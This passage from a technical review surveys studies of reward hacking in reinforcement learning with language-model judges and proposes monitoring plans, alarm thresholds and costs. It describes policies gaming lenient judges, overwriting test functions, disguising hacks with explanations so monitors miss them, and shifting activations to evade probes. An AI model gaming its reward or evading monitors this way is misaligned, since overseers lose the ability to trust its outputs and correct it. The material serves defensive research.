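|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Judge Gets Played*, factual questions | GPT-4o with a reference answer | Text match with the reference | 31.3% judged correct, 6.7% containing the reference | Correct answers in other words, and why the judge accepted wrong ones |
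| Huang and colleagues, mathematics | Fine-tuned 1.5B model behind a rule-based program | GPT-4o re-grading 1,000 answers per checkpoint | Scores parted at about step 450 | Anything that happened between checkpoints |
| Zhou, grade-school mathematics | The policy's own model, no reference | Hidden exact check | Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, accuracy stayed at 20% | Tasks without a known answer |
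| Wang, grade-school mathematics | Qwen2.5 3B, no reference | Hidden exact check | Acceptance rose from 57% to 91%, accuracy fell from 33% to 25% | Some correct answers in a changed format |
| Lyu and colleagues, mathematics | Seven judges with references | Exact check every ten steps | Accepted errors rose in 12 of 36 runs | Patterns outside a list of 14 |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, medical, weak judge | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | Three stronger judges, same rubrics | Exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% | Faults that the rubrics left out |
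| The same study, medical, strong judge | GPT-OSS-120B with rubrics | The three judges without rubrics | They preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts | When the decline began |
| Liu and colleagues, open-ended requests | Qwen3 4B trained to reason | gpt-oss-120b re-grading, then reading | Only reading exposed the invented policies | The re-grading missed the whole exploit |
| CHERRL, planted biases | Qwen3.5 27B plus a bonus | An agent reading the logs | Located onsets between steps 68 and 478 | Its false-alarm rate is unknown |

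In all these cases of exploitation, the reward kept rising or stayed high. The evidence came from information that the training judge did not supply, such as a reference answer, another model's verdict or a reader's knowledge. We would expect this from the proof by Moya and colleagues. But the table cannot show how often such checks succeed in general, since researchers wrote up these runs because something exposed the exploitation, and a run in which every check failed would look like a success.

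### How the runs differed

Some exploits took over within a few hundred steps, while others built up over a whole run. In the factual-question run, the judged score stayed flat for about 400 steps and then jumped, but the medical run with the weak judge had no comparable jump.

One reason may be that the medical policy didn't need to discover anything new. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from its four main runs. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge filled in content itself, and in 29% it matched the response to the criterion imprecisely. These shares hardly changed during training. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, in nearly the same mix. Reading the first disagreements between judges in a rubric run would therefore probably show which errors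 will spread later. That might not have worked for the fake refusals in the run by Liu and colleagues, where the held-out score rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

Speed and response length can reveal empty answers but may miss plausible wrong ones. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, runs in which a degenerate pattern took over averaged 2.7 hours because the responses became so short, while other runs took 5.5 to 7 hours. A sudden speed-up is therefore a warning sign that needs no extra checks to detect. But in one of Wang's set-ups, the fluent wrong solutions that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens, compared with 183 for the rest, so neither speed nor length would have revealed them.

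Reference answers didn't prevent exploitation of GPT-4o or the small mathematics judge, but they made it much easier to find because a program could compare the policy's answers with them.

Comparing policies trained with a weak judge and a strong one helps separate the judge's errors from flaws in the rubric. Judges working without rubrics rated the policies' overall quality on a seven-point scale. In medicine, they rated the policy trained with the weak judge 2.26 points below the untrained model, and the one trained with the strong judge about one point below. In science, the drop was 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Better judging removed more than half of the drop in both fields, and much of the rest plausibly came from what the rubrics rewarded.

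### Matching the check to the failure

An exact check is the best way to catch empty or wrong answers wherever a program can tell right from wrong. Its weak point is finding the final answer in the text. Wang examined 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, all from set-ups where the policy's format had drifted. The program had misread 17 of them, 12 of them from a single set-up.

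In another set-up, the marker that introduces the final answer appeared in 73% to 95% of rollouts during the first 50 steps, but in at most 2% during the next 50. When the marker was missing, Wang's program took the last number in the text as the answer. A program that required the marker would have marked nearly every answer wrong in those later steps and raised a false alarm. Developers should record how many answers the program can read as well as how many it accepts.

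A stronger held-out judge detects lenient marking well, where the training judge gives credit that an answer hasn't earned, as long as the exploit doesn't fool both judges. The held-out judge should use the same rubric as the training judge, so that a difference between their scores reflects the marking. To find faults that the rubric omits, the held-out judge should compare whole answers without the rubric. Both comparisons are needed because each misses the other kind of failure.

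Reading is the best check for strategies nobody foresaw, such as the invented policies, as long as the reader knows the subject well enough.

Counting the wrong answers a grader accepts cannot reveal the correct answers it rejects, such as those about the former capitals. To find these, developers need the comparison Yue and Vance suggest with the untrained policy's consistent answers.

### What a monitoring plan costs

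Take a run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each, the size that Lyu and colleagues chose. The training judge makes 76,800 calls. A plan that covers each kind of failure might look like this:

| Check | Size and interval | Added over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 200 answers every 10 steps | 6,000 checks by a program |
| Three held-out judges with the rubric | 300 prompts every 25 steps | 10,800 calls |
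| The same judges without the rubric | 100 prompts at steps 100, 200 and 300, in both orders | 1,800 calls |
| Reading | 30 answers every 50 steps | 180 answers, or six hours at two minutes each |

The starting measurements add 200 exact checks, 900 judge calls and 30 answers to read. The comparison without a rubric pairs each new answer with one from the untrained model, and each judge gets the pair in both orders because order can affect the verdict.

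The 10,800 calls with the rubric are only 14% of the number that the training judge makes, but they go to more expensive models. Yang and colleagues used two judges whose prices differed 20-fold. At that ratio, the panel would cost as much as 216,000 calls to the training judge, nearly three times the run's entire grading bill. To save money, a single held-out judge can grade every checkpoint, with the other two brought in only when its score and the training judge's diverge. This cuts the panel's cost by two thirds if the scores never diverge.

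The policy also has to generate the answers to be checked. The exact checks and the panel together need 9,600, an eighth as many as the run itself produces. The self-internalization gap, which compares the policy's probabilities with and without the rubric, needs no judges but requires more answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* drew ten answers for each of 300 prompts at every checkpoint. Over 12 checkpoints, that would be 36,000 answers, nearly half as many as the run produces, and the policy has to score each one twice.

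How much this matters depends on how much compute grading already uses. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to host the reasoning judges, for about 120 hours per run. Lyu and colleagues ran both the policy and a much smaller judge on one GPU. Their tests of which patterns each judge accepts took about 12 hours on a smaller GPU, and developers can run such tests before training starts.

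Reading is cheap by comparison. At two minutes each, the 100 outputs that exposed the fake refusals would take a little over three hours.

### What should count as an alarm

A single high reading is a reason to look at some answers, but not to stop a run. For the exact check, a reasonable starting point is the onset rule that Lyu and colleagues used, which requires a 5-point rise in two consecutive evaluations. However, developers should count every accepted error, including those that match no known pattern.

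The panel check should track the gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score on the same answers, again compared with step 0. This gap normally varies by different amounts on different tasks. Grading several separate samples from the starting policy shows how much it varies without training, and the threshold should be above that level. A fall in the panel's score while the reward rises is a stronger signal, but it may come late. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score levelled off long before it fell.

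If a reader finds a new strategy that earns undeserved reward, the developer can define it, count how often it appears at earlier checkpoints, and act on that count without waiting for another round of reading.

#### Repeated looks

With a 2.5% chance of a false rise at each evaluation, a run in which nothing changes has a 53% chance of at least one over 30 independent evaluations:

$$1 - 0.975^{30} \approx 0.53$$

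Adding the panel's 12 evaluations at the same threshold raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 65%. Requiring two high readings in a row reduces it sharply. The exact check alone has 29 pairs of neighbouring evaluations, each with a 0.025² chance that both readings are high, so the total chance is at most about 2%.

That calculation assumes the developer knows the starting rate almost exactly. If that rate comes from just 200 answers and happens to be too low, every later reading will look too high, and two in a row become much more likely. The chance of a false alarm over the run then rises to roughly 5%. Checking 1,000 answers at step 0 would remove most of this problem, and a program can do that easily.

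Waiting for confirmation also lets the run continue after an exploit has taken hold. If that happens just after one evaluation, the exact check will confirm the exploit 20 steps later, after 5,120 more rollouts. The panel, which runs every 25 steps, will take 50 steps and 12,800 rollouts to confirm it.

#### Fixing the threshold beforehand

A developer who chooses a threshold after seeing the curves can make almost any run look safe or unsafe. It is tempting to choose one that makes the run look safe, because stopping a run wastes money and a small rise is easy to dismiss.

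Wang's results depended on the threshold used to define onset. Before the runs, Wang defined onset as the point where the judge's false-positive rate had moved halfway from its starting value to 100%. With the smallest policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge, that rate rose from 16% to 47%, but only one of four runs reached the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 30% of the way put the typical onset at step 49. The threshold also affected a comparison between policies of different sizes. At 50%, size seemed to matter only under the 7-billion-parameter judge, whereas at 30% it mattered under the 3-billion-parameter judge.

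Wang reported both thresholds and identified which analyses came later. Writing down a threshold lets others see when someone has changed it, though it doesn't make the threshold a good one. The same record should include the steps to take after an alarm, such as saving a checkpoint, pausing training and reading a set number of accepted answers.

### When a check becomes part of the reward

If developers respond to an alarm by penalising whatever the check found, the policy can earn more either by giving up the exploit or by finding a version that the check misses. The check is then part of the training judge, and the proof by Moya and colleagues applies to the two together, so their combined verdicts cannot reveal errors that both accept.

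When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited first, the policy switched to another. This simple repair delayed the onset of exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Using the panel's score to pick the best of 12 checkpoints also puts optimisation pressure on the check, but much less than training on that score would. It may favour a checkpoint that the panel happens to overrate, but it doesn't train the policy on the panel's mistakes.

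#### Penalties from a judge or a probe

In November 2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested monitors that penalize reward hacking during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with ten 400-step runs per setting. Tests supplied the main reward, but the policy could overwrite the function that ran them. The monitor subtracted a penalty from the reward when it detected such a hack. It was either a language-model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

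Most runs with a basic version of either monitor still ended in reward hacking. The policy learned to make its hacks look harmless. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code was 5% without a monitor and 29% with the judge. The share that printed a list of labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge missed hacks with these features slightly more often, but the correlations were very weak, so no single feature explains its failure.

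Simulated monitors with random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The rewards help explain this. A successful hack earned 3.5 points and the penalty for being caught was 3, so hacks averaged 0.8 points against a monitor that caught 90% of them. An honest attempt was worth about 1.25 points, even after some unfair penalties. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but if it learns to write hacks that a real monitor catches only half the time, those hacks average 2 points, more than an honest attempt.

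In the first three runs with the judge penalty, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Accuracy on the same outputs also fell for three judges not used in training: DeepSeek V4 Flash (by 34%), Kimi K2.5 (33%) and GLM 5.1 (30%). A held-out judge may therefore be a poor replacement for one that has become part of the reward.

When training penalised rollouts that a probe flagged, the policy first wrote hacks that the probe missed, and later its internal activations shifted so that the probe detected even less. Removing flagged rollouts instead of penalising them prevented that shift, but hacks that the probe had never recognised still spread. At the highest penalty setting, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers.

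Results had looked more promising on an earlier benchmark with the same loophole, which used three runs of 200 steps per setting. A probe penalty kept hacking at almost zero, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, one of the three runs ended in hacking. The judge was only about 50% accurate during training, and when its flags were used to remove rollouts instead of penalising them, two of three runs ended in hacking. The later study used a different probe, longer training and more runs, so it is unclear why the results differed. Three successful runs were also too few to show that the earlier probe was reliable.

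#### Keeping another check outside

Adding a check to the reward can still reduce hacking. In the November study, the researchers improved their monitors by making them flag more responses, using a more capable judge and adding easier problems. On medical questions, where the policy had learned to agree with patients' wrong suggestions, the improved judge penalty reduced this agreement to the level of a run without the loophole. On short biographies, where the policy had been inventing facts, it cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points, compared with 9 for the best probe.

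A lower hacking rate does not by itself show that such a repair succeeded, because the policy may have learned less overall. Yang and colleagues therefore also track the full reward on the training task. In the November study, with the loophole closed, the policy solved 19.4% of programming problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor and 12.7% after training with a Qwen3 judge, although the two monitors had been about equally accurate before training.

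The researchers could make these comparisons because they had test results that the policy could not overwrite. A developer who puts the panel into the reward should likewise keep the exact check, including its prompts and answers, out of the reward. For tasks with no exact answer, people could grade a fresh sample instead, ideally without seeing the panel's verdicts.
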